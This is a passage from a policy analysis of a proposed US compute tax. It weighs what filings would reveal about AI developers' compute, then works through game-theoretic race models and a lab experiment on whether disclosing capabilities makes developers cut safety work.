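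The largest cloud companies are the suppliers most likely to compete with their customers, but they would not need such a certificate. Smaller operators would need one, but few of them train leading models, so a rival would benefit only if an operator's staff passed the information on. Congress could prevent even that by having customers certify their spending directly to the IRS.

### Court cases and theft

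A company that disputes its tax bill in court may have to reveal figures it would rather keep secret. The ATO says information has reached the public this way only in rare instances. Judges can seal commercially sensitive evidence. A case may also take years, so any figures made public are likely to describe hardware that developers have since replaced.

British experience also suggests that disputes may be uncommon. The UK government reported in 2025 that HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud in the digital services tax, and only limited disagreement with taxpayers over how to interpret the rules. An American compute tax might produce more litigation at first, because the tax bills would be larger and courts would have to settle questions such as what counts as half of a data centre's services. Developers worried about secrecy might prefer to settle with the IRS, even if that meant paying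 more tax.

Theft could reveal far more than a court case. Charles Littlejohn, who worked for an IRS contractor, stole the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to *The New York Times* and ProPublica. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. He acted for political reasons, not to supply a competitor, but competitors can read any return that newspapers publish.

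A thief who stole compute tax returns would get the schedules as well as the totals. For a tax on receipts, the schedules might list the cost of servers at each site, and for a levy on training runs, they might describe the models. A law that required less detail on the return would reduce what a thief could learn. The IRS would hold these records for every developer that filed in the United States, which would make it an attractive target for foreign governments as well as rivals.

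## How much do compute figures say about a developer's progress?

Rivals can already estimate each other's compute fairly well without a tax. They know much less about what each developer does with it, and they would not learn this from most of the proposed tax returns.

### What rivals already know

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of computing power for five leading developers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025.

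| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosure that its computers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts into a number of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia hardware, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia sold around that time, and divides the added power by what each type of chip draws. As a check, Epoch also divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million, close to the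 1.74 million from the power method. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

Anthropic had published no power figure, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Developers evidently study each other's compute already. Because OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small, Epoch allowed for a larger error and looked for other evidence. Epoch tracks large data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. It estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's own AI chips.

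The gap between the two companies is wider when measured by spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. Epoch suggests Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. A tax on receipts might therefore have made Anthropic look less than half OpenAI's size, while a tax on electricity would have put it closer to three quarters.

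Investor filings have recently revealed a lot about compute spending. Anthropic published its share registration document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and listed its shares in November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use.

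The filing also lists Anthropic's main suppliers, with the amounts, dates and cancellation terms of the contracts. It left the total blank at first, and press estimates varied widely. One was up to $567 billion (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), and another, by the *New York Times*, was up to $807 billion (cited in The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). An amended version in November put purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The contracts run as late as 2036, so they are probably more useful to a rival trying to plan ahead than a tax return, which would cover only a past period. However, the filing doesn't give computing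 capacity in gigawatts or the share of each type of chip.

Even this filing partly confirmed what people already knew. The press had put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure from the prospectus, which was $7.3 billion. If the two figures cover the same costs, the earlier reports were only about 7 percent too low. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's filing had also already disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would reportedly pay $1.25 billion a month for xAI's compute.

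OpenAI's registration document is still not public. The company submitted it confidentially in June and announced the submission because it expected a leak, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. It has since pushed its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that leaked accounts show OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft.

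Outsiders can also follow the supply of chips. By 4 November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had estimated how many of Google's AI chips Broadcom shipped in the quarter that ended in September, and few tax authorities would publish anything that fast.

Rivals can also learn about a developer by hiring its staff. Meta hired heavily from other developers in 2025. A confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from handing over documents, but she can still remember which experiments failed. She may know little about her old employer's electricity bill but a great deal about how it trains models, which is closer to what a rival wants to know.

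Current compute estimates are weakest for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, so a tax return has the most room to improve them there. They are weak mainly because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI, advertising and cloud customers. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of its machine learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of the total, counting its share of that cloud business. A return listing all of Google's chips would barely narrow this range.

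### What is still hidden

There is no known public estimate of the compute used to train any 2026 frontier model that is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the parameters private. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, which was released a year earlier and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have probably done larger runs since Grok 4 without disclosing their size.

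Knowing how many chips a developer has does not settle the question. If OpenAI had used its whole fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for one training run of 90 days, with each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run would have come to

(1.74 × 10^6) × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is ten times the figure for Grok 4. OpenAI obviously did not do this, because it had about a billion users to serve, but the true figure could be almost anywhere below that limit.

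Rivals could better judge a developer's progress if they knew how it split its compute between research, training and serving users, but only parts of that split are public. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, including training, and about half to serve users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic could presumably move chips from serving customers to a training run within a quarter without changing its total chip-hours.

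The share of compute that goes to safety work matters a lot in a race model, but it is even harder to find. Anthropic has reported that safety work took 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A rival could not have learned of the delay by counting chips, since Anthropic could have used them for other work.

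### Compute and capability

Compute does predict capability, which is why anyone wants these figures. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they increased compute and chose the best model size for each amount, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

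loss ∝ (compute)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11 percent. Lower loss has generally come with much better performance on practical tasks, though nobody can tell from the curve exactly which tasks a model will manage.

The curve describes one way of training. A developer that finds a better architecture, cleaner data or a better training method can get the same loss from fewer FLOP. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei guessed that the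 current rate was about fourfold a year.

Efficiency in serving models varies even more with the task. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This range is a reason not to treat efficiency as one number that applies to everything a model does, though it doesn't measure training efficiency.

Researchers combine the two factors in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If two developers each used 10^26 FLOP to train a model, but one was a year ahead in its methods, its effective compute would be 2.8 times as large. The estimates above describe the field as a whole, and developers keep their best methods secret, so a rival has to guess how far ahead or behind a particular company's methods are.

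OpenAI's models show that training compute can be a poor measure of progress. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a more capable model, that August. OpenAI published neither model's training compute, but in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 probably took less. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI started from a smaller model and put more effort into a later stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. At the time, that stage gave more improvement per FLOP than training a larger model on more text. A rival that saw only the FLOP for each run might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down. OpenAI's total research compute was still growing, so a rival that saw only that figure would have concluded the opposite.

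### How much uncertainty would a filing remove?

Suppose developer B wants to know the effective compute behind developer A's next model. All the spreads here are invented for illustration. It is easiest to measure the uncertainty in powers of ten, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add. Say B's uncertainty about the physical compute in A's training run has a standard deviation of 0.3, which means that being wrong by a factor of two is quite ordinary. Its uncertainty about A's efficiency is 0.4, a factor of 2.5, or about eleven months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. If the two are independent, their variances add:

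0.3² + 0.4² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and √0.25 = 0.5

B's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If a filing reveals the physical compute exactly, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.4. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 36 percent.

But this is the best case, since the bills now in Congress would at most reveal something about A's total compute, which outsiders already know quite well. Epoch's ranges for the five developers correspond to standard deviations of only about 0.03 to 0.13. If B's standard deviation of 0.3 combines 0.1 from uncertainty about the size of A's fleet with about 0.28 from uncertainty about the share of it that goes into the run, a filing that reveals the total removes only the 0.1. That reduces the variance by 0.01 out of 0.25, or 4 percent.

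These spreads can also be expressed in months. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute at the frontier grows about 14-fold a year, or 1.15 powers of ten.

| What B learns | Remaining standard deviation | Variance removed | Equivalent in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 percent | 5.2 |
| A's total compute | 0.49 | 4 percent | 5.1 |
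| Compute in A's training run | 0.40 | 36 percent | 4.2 |

So even a perfect figure for the training run would only reduce B's uncertainty about A's position from about five months to about four.

This result could change if B knows less about A's current fleet than assumed. Epoch published its estimates for the end of 2025 in September 2026, and a fleet that triples every year can change a lot in nine months. If B's uncertainty about the current fleet were 0.2 instead of 0.1, with the overall uncertainty still 0.5, a prompt return would remove 16 percent of the variance.

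Compute and efficiency may also be correlated. A developer short of chips has more reason to use them efficiently, so learning that A used little compute would also be evidence that A used it well. If the correlation is −0.5, even knowing the exact compute for the run would remove only about 8 percent of the variance. On the other hand, developers discover better methods by running experiments, which take compute. If the correlation is +0.5, knowing the run's exact compute would remove 68 percent. Which link is stronger is unclear and may well differ from one developer to another.

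### The DeepSeek case

In January 2025 a compute figure from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous, and many people misread it, though nobody has shown it to be false. DeepSeek had reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China to comply with American export controls. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. Meta had used about 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its models released in July 2024, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

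The figure covered only the official training of V3. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It was also based on an hourly rental price rather than the cost of owning a cluster, and it did not include staff costs.

Few people paid attention to these limits when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January. The $5.6 million figure circulated as the cost of R1, or of matching American AI in general. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, cutting its market value by about $593 billion, as Reuters reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Other news also contributed to the fall, including R1's quality and the success of DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek didn't give a cost for R1 itself until that September, when its paper in *Nature*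 put the training beyond V3 at $294,000.

Others concluded that DeepSeek must be hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips and could not talk about them because of the export controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips, but of several types in the same generation, and that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek has not confirmed either estimate.

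DeepSeek could have had a much larger fleet than it used to train V3 without contradicting its published figure of 2.788 million chip-hours. The training run used 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to supply that total. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the run used about 4 percent of them, and a compute tax return for that period could have shown up to about 25 times as many chip-hours as the technical report.

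Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, read the figure more carefully, though he was also arguing for tighter export controls. He judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. To judge this, he had to know how good V3 was and how quickly other developers' methods had been improving. A rival might have concluded from the $5.6 million alone that DeepSeek was far ahead, or from a count of its chips alone that it was hopelessly behind.

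## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make a race more dangerous?

In the best-known model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely as developers know more about capabilities, including their own. But the model's formulas allow exceptions, and there are more of them when luck helps decide who wins. The effect of disclosure depends on how much developers mind losing to each other, how widely their capabilities differ, and how reliably a small lead wins.

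### A race without luck

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several developers racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each starts with a capability x, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to an upper limit µ. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a developer down, so its performance is x − s, and the developer with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

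A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the developer does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

The limit µ is the strongest possible developer's lead in capability over the weakest, divided by the performance a developer gains by dropping all its precautions. If dropping all safety work saved three months, and the strongest developer would otherwise finish a year before the weakest, µ would be 4. Nobody has measured µ for the real race. Anthropic reported using a small share of its research compute for safety work, so a developer might gain little by dropping it. But testing a finished model for weeks could delay a developer far more than that share implies.

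The model has three versions, which differ only in what the developers know. The solution to each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own. The steps below are for two developers.

**No information.** Neither developer knows any capability, even its own, so both choose the same s. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains it e × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

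(ε/µ) × e × s = ε/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If this comes to more than 1, both developers choose complete safety.

**Private information.** Each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, safety is a fixed fraction k of capability, so a developer's performance is x(1 − k). Cutting safety by ε now lets it overtake any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own, which adds ε/((1 − k)µ) to its chance of winning. Each extra win gains it e × kx. It would have won anyway with probability x/µ, and those wins become riskier by ε. Setting the two equal gives

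e × kx/(1 − k) = x, so k = 1/(1 + e) and s = x/(1 + e)

Strong developers are therefore careful and weak ones are not.

**Public information.** Both capabilities are known, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. The most the laggard can get by overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ, while staying behind gets it (1 − e)s. The leader can be as safe as it likes up to the point where overtaking starts to pay:

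s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

Only the lead matters here. A very capable developer with an equally capable rival takes no precautions at all.

Averaging over all the capabilities the two developers might have gives the probability of a disaster.

| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(2e) | 1 − µ/(2e), or 0 if µ is at least 2e |
| Private | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e; otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
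| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e; otherwise e/µ − e²/(3µ²) |

Take two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2:

No information: 2/(2 × 1) = 1, so both are completely safe and the risk is 0

Private: 2²/(3 × 2²) = 0.33

Public: 1/2 − 1/12 = 0.42

Each step towards openness makes the race more dangerous. Now take milder rivals in a race where skill matters less, with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5:

No information: 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.50

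Private: 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78

Public: 1 − 1/3 = 0.67

Ignorance is still safest, but for developers that already know their own strength, learning their rival's would make a disaster less likely.

### Who gambles, and when

A developer that doesn't know its rival's capability takes risks when its own capability is low, because it will probably lose if it is careful. If it knows its rival's capability, it takes risks when the two are close. Three pairs of developers from the bitter race (e = 1, µ = 2) show how much the effects of disclosure can vary.

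| Capabilities | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The pair at 1.9 and 1.8 are both strong. When neither knows the other's capability, each assumes it is probably ahead and takes nearly full precautions. Once they learn they are almost level, they drop most of those precautions. For the pair at 1.2 and 0.1, disclosure removes the danger, because the leader learns it is far enough ahead to take full precautions. The weak pair would take risks with or without disclosure.

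The overall effect depends on how common each kind of pair is. When µ is small, most developers are weak relative to what they could gain by cutting corners, so secrecy leads to a lot of gambling. As µ rises, weak winners become rare much faster than close races do, because a weak developer wins only if both are weak. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

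The formulas therefore have a switching point. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private if µ is below about 1.67. At 0.25 the switch comes at about 2.17, and at 0.9 at about 1.44. If enmity is 1, public information is never safer. Where µ is at least 1 + e, public information is the more dangerous when

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

At high values of µ the risks are low, but disclosure multiplies them. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk for two developers is 1.3 percent under private information and 9.7 percent under public information. With five developers, the risk rises from 0.5 percent to 22 percent. A larger field makes a weak winner less likely, but it also makes the leader more likely to have a close rival.

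Enmity is the hardest of these numbers to guess for companies. At a value of 1, a developer's managers would consider a competitor's safe AI as bad as a catastrophe that harms everyone, including them. That seems too extreme for two firms whose investors, staff and customers overlap, though it may be closer to how some officials think about a race between countries. When enmity is lower, disclosure helps in more of the possible races.

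### Adding luck

In the Armstrong model, a developer that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Public information is dangerous largely because of this, since two level developers each stand to gain everything from a tiny cut in safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the certainty with odds. They write about two states developing a military technology, but the structure is otherwise that of Armstrong and colleagues. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' performances after subtracting safety, then

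probability that side 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures decisiveness. When m is 0, each side wins half the time whatever it does. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a side wins 65 percent of the time if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

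The case of two exactly level rivals who can see each other shows what luck does. If one of them cuts safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Each extra win gains it e × s, and the half of races that it would have won anyway become riskier by ε:

(m/4) × e × s = 1/2, so s = 2/(m × e)

With an enmity of 0.9, equally capable rivals choose a safety level of 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.37 when m is 6. They take full precautions when m is below about 2.2, and would take none if luck played no part.

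Luck helps much less when rivals are far apart. If their capabilities differ by 0.5 and m is 6, solving the equations numerically gives the leader a safety of 0.63 and the laggard 0.29. The laggard wins 28 percent of the time, so the overall risk is 0.46. Without luck, the leader would always win with a safety of 0.56, for a slightly lower risk of 0.44. So luck mainly protects against close races, which are what made public information dangerous. When capabilities are private, developers never learn that they are level. Each expects a wider gap, so a little luck changes its chances of winning less and gives it less reason to become more careful.

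Emery-Xu and colleagues prove several results about the three cases. Without any information, both sides choose

s = µ/(2e × [F(µ) − F(0)])

or full safety if that is lower, where F is the distribution of capability once luck is added. Luck makes the bracket smaller than 1, so both sides are safer than in the Armstrong model. In the no-information and private cases, risk always rises with decisiveness unless it is zero. In the public case they prove only that risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to 0. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. Whether public information is safer than private depends on m.

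They plot the three risks for µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public information is safer than private up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. A preliminary draft of the paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives some of the numbers. At m = 4 the risk is 0.36 under private information and 0.31 under public information. At m = 7 it is 0.45 and 0.47. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these figures, but they are far too high for that and fit 0.9.)

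These settings make disclosure look fairly harmless even in a very decisive race. As m grows without limit, the closed forms put both risks at about 0.495, with the risk under public information higher by less than 0.0001. The two are so close because 1.44 is almost exactly the switching point for an enmity of 0.9. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the limit would be the earlier 0.33 against 0.42, and disclosure would be clearly harmful in a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition for public information to be riskier in the limit with a cube where the closed forms give a square, so their version is unreliable for finding the switching point.

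Another change to the basic model raises the risk in every case. The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing developer may also test or release something dangerous. If the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's, each developer benefits less from its own caution and so is less cautious. With no information, no luck, µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk of disaster rises from 0.20 to 0.56. AI developers release models throughout the race, even when they are behind, so the real race probably lies somewhere between these two assumptions.

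In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that luck may explain why AI labs regularly publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety, which the Armstrong model would not predict. This is weak evidence, because the labs might invest even more if they knew less about each other, and they may have reasons for safety work unrelated to the race, such as keeping customers. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including the one they describe.

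### Arms races as illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to four historical cases, one for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (private or public).

The missile gap is their example of a large gap under private information. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. On this reading, a country that thought it was behind took risks that accurate information would have prevented.

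In the case of Sputnik, public knowledge of a small gap sped up the race. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority, but he reversed course after the Soviet launch in October 1957. The United States tried and failed to launch a satellite that December, then put one into orbit in January 1958.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. Rivals who did not know how far it had got did not race to match it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the gap between the nuclear powers and other states was large and publicly known. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but no realistic hope of catching up, and both stayed out of the race. North Korea, which was far more hostile to its rivals, entered it.

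These cases show how the mechanisms might work, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the four combinations and each has other explanations. For example, states that joined the treaty got help with civilian nuclear power and faced retaliation if they cheated. Classing South Africa as close to a capable leader is also odd, since the superpowers it was hiding from had vast arsenals. The missile count measures how fast the United States built missiles, not how carefully.

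The missile gap also fits the private-information case poorly. In the model, developers don't know a rival's capability but do know the odds, and nobody lies, whereas the American mistake came from a bluff. The episode also does little to confirm the paper's account of Soviet motives, because different versions of the paper use it to support different accounts. In an August 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe Soviet leaders who knew they were ahead and therefore took their time. In the published version, the same leaders exaggerate their strength in the hope that the United States will give up.

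Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But better estimates also showed that a bomb could be built, which could have sped up the project even if decisiveness had stayed the same.

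### When a known gap is dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in their working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a wide gap that everyone can see can make a race more dangerous, whereas it makes the race safer in the models discussed so far. They describe a race over many periods between two states, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both sides see both levels, and each chooses whether to deploy the technology or wait. Knowledge may grow in the meantime. A side that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. It can reduce the danger by deploying a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

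A simplified version with a single decision shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, which costs it e. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w, at no cost, and causes a disaster with probability d, which costs it 1. Otherwise its rival wins. Deploying is better if

d + e × (1 − w − d) < e, which simplifies to e × (w + d) > d

With a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if enmity is above 0.25. With a 2 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, it gambles only if enmity is above 0.83.

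The full model uses the same product, enmity times the chance that the laggard's weaker technology ends the race, whatever the outcome, but its threshold is more complicated. When the product is above the threshold, a race with a leader and a laggard is more dangerous than a tie. When it is below, the tie is more dangerous because a laggard waits until it has caught up. If the product is very low, neither side takes any risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where deploying the weaker version carries little risk, deploying at the limit carries moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

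In this model, two evenly matched rivals can be careful because each has a fair chance of winning with a version it understands. A developer that is behind has a chance only if it deploys something it barely understands. The leader may then deploy earlier than it would like, to end the race before the other developer causes a disaster.

The Stafford model differs from the Armstrong model mainly in that a laggard can try to win before the leader has finished, and may succeed. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a large lead can take full precautions and still be impossible to overtake. Which model is more realistic for AI depends on whether a developer a year behind could win anything important by releasing an untested system now. It might win customers, but it is harder to see how it would gain the lasting advantage these models assume.

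Both sides in the Stafford model always see each other's knowledge level, so the model cannot show whether secrecy would be safer. It does suggest that telling a bitter and fairly capable laggard how far behind it is will not necessarily calm it down. Stafford and colleagues also note that greater openness could turn hopeless laggards into capable ones by letting them learn the leader's methods, though most compute tax filings would not reveal those methods.

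### From the models to tax filings

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a race is safest when developers have no information about capabilities, including their own. No tax law could bring that about, because developers know a good deal about their own capability whatever they file. Rivals also already have decent estimates of each other's compute, so the real race is somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases. If rivals learned what was in the filings, the race could only move closer to the public-information case.

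The filings probably would not change the danger much. In the earlier worked example, knowing a rival's total compute removed 4 percent of the variance, and knowing the compute in its training run removed 36 percent. If risk changed in proportion, the bitter race above would become more dangerous by about 0.3 percentage points with total compute and 3 points with training-run compute. The milder race would become safer by about 0.4 and 4 points, respectively. These estimates are only a rough guide, because none of these models solves the case of partial information and the response need not be proportional. A noisy figure could convince two developers that they are level when they are not, and both might drop precautions needlessly.

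Emery and colleagues argue in their draft that an existing lead is likely to be more decisive if developers can reach very powerful AI by scaling up known methods. If they first need new ideas, luck matters more. Compute filings would be most informative when progress depends on compute, but that is also when public information is more dangerous in the Emery-Xu model. When progress depends on ideas, disclosure should be safer, but the filings would reveal less about who is ahead. This makes compute filings less likely to deliver the benefits of openness in the model.

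There is still some basis for that hope, because decisiveness depends on more than compute. Two developers with equal fleets might still be unsure whose next training run will work, or whether either run will be enough. If m is 3 and enmity is 0.5, the formula for level rivals gives full safety, even when both know they are level.

A national tax would also create one-sided visibility, which none of these models covers. If the filings became public, a Chinese developer that did not have to file could see its American rivals but remain hidden from them. The leading American developer might learn that it is comfortably ahead of the other American developers and still cut corners because it has to guess the Chinese developer's capability.

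The most important difference between the models and the real race is that the models fix capability in advance, or in the Stafford case let it grow at a fixed rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by saying that technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. That describes AI developers poorly, because their chip fleets can triple in a year. A rival that sees a compute figure can buy more chips instead of choosing between caution and corner-cutting.

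In the bitter race with public capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, the leader is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety of 0.6 and the risk is 0.4. If the laggard sees the leader's compute and buys enough to raise its own capability to 1.4, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 0.8. If the leader then buys the same amount, the lead returns to 0.6 and the risk to 0.4, but both developers have spent a great deal, and powerful AI will probably arrive sooner.

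A laggard could also buy chips instead of cutting some corners. It has less need to skip its tests if it can catch up by spending, at least while chips are for sale and investors will pay for them. The fixed-capability models cannot show which of these responses would be stronger.

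## How have rivals reacted to disclosure in practice?

When companies can see each other's figures, they often become more alike. Danish concrete makers raised their prices to the same level after the government published them, and American factories cut their greenhouse gas emissions once they could compare themselves with similar factories. If AI developers reacted to compute figures the same way, those with less compute would probably buy more. It is harder to tell whether they would also cut safety work, because the evidence comes from one small experiment and a few incidents at AI companies.

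### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people recruited online to race each other as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

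The players also earned a little in each round: 1 unit each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and, if only one was unsafe, 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one. At the end, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

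In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 9 + 50 = 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it can expect

(8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × (1 − 0.9/9) ≈ 99 units

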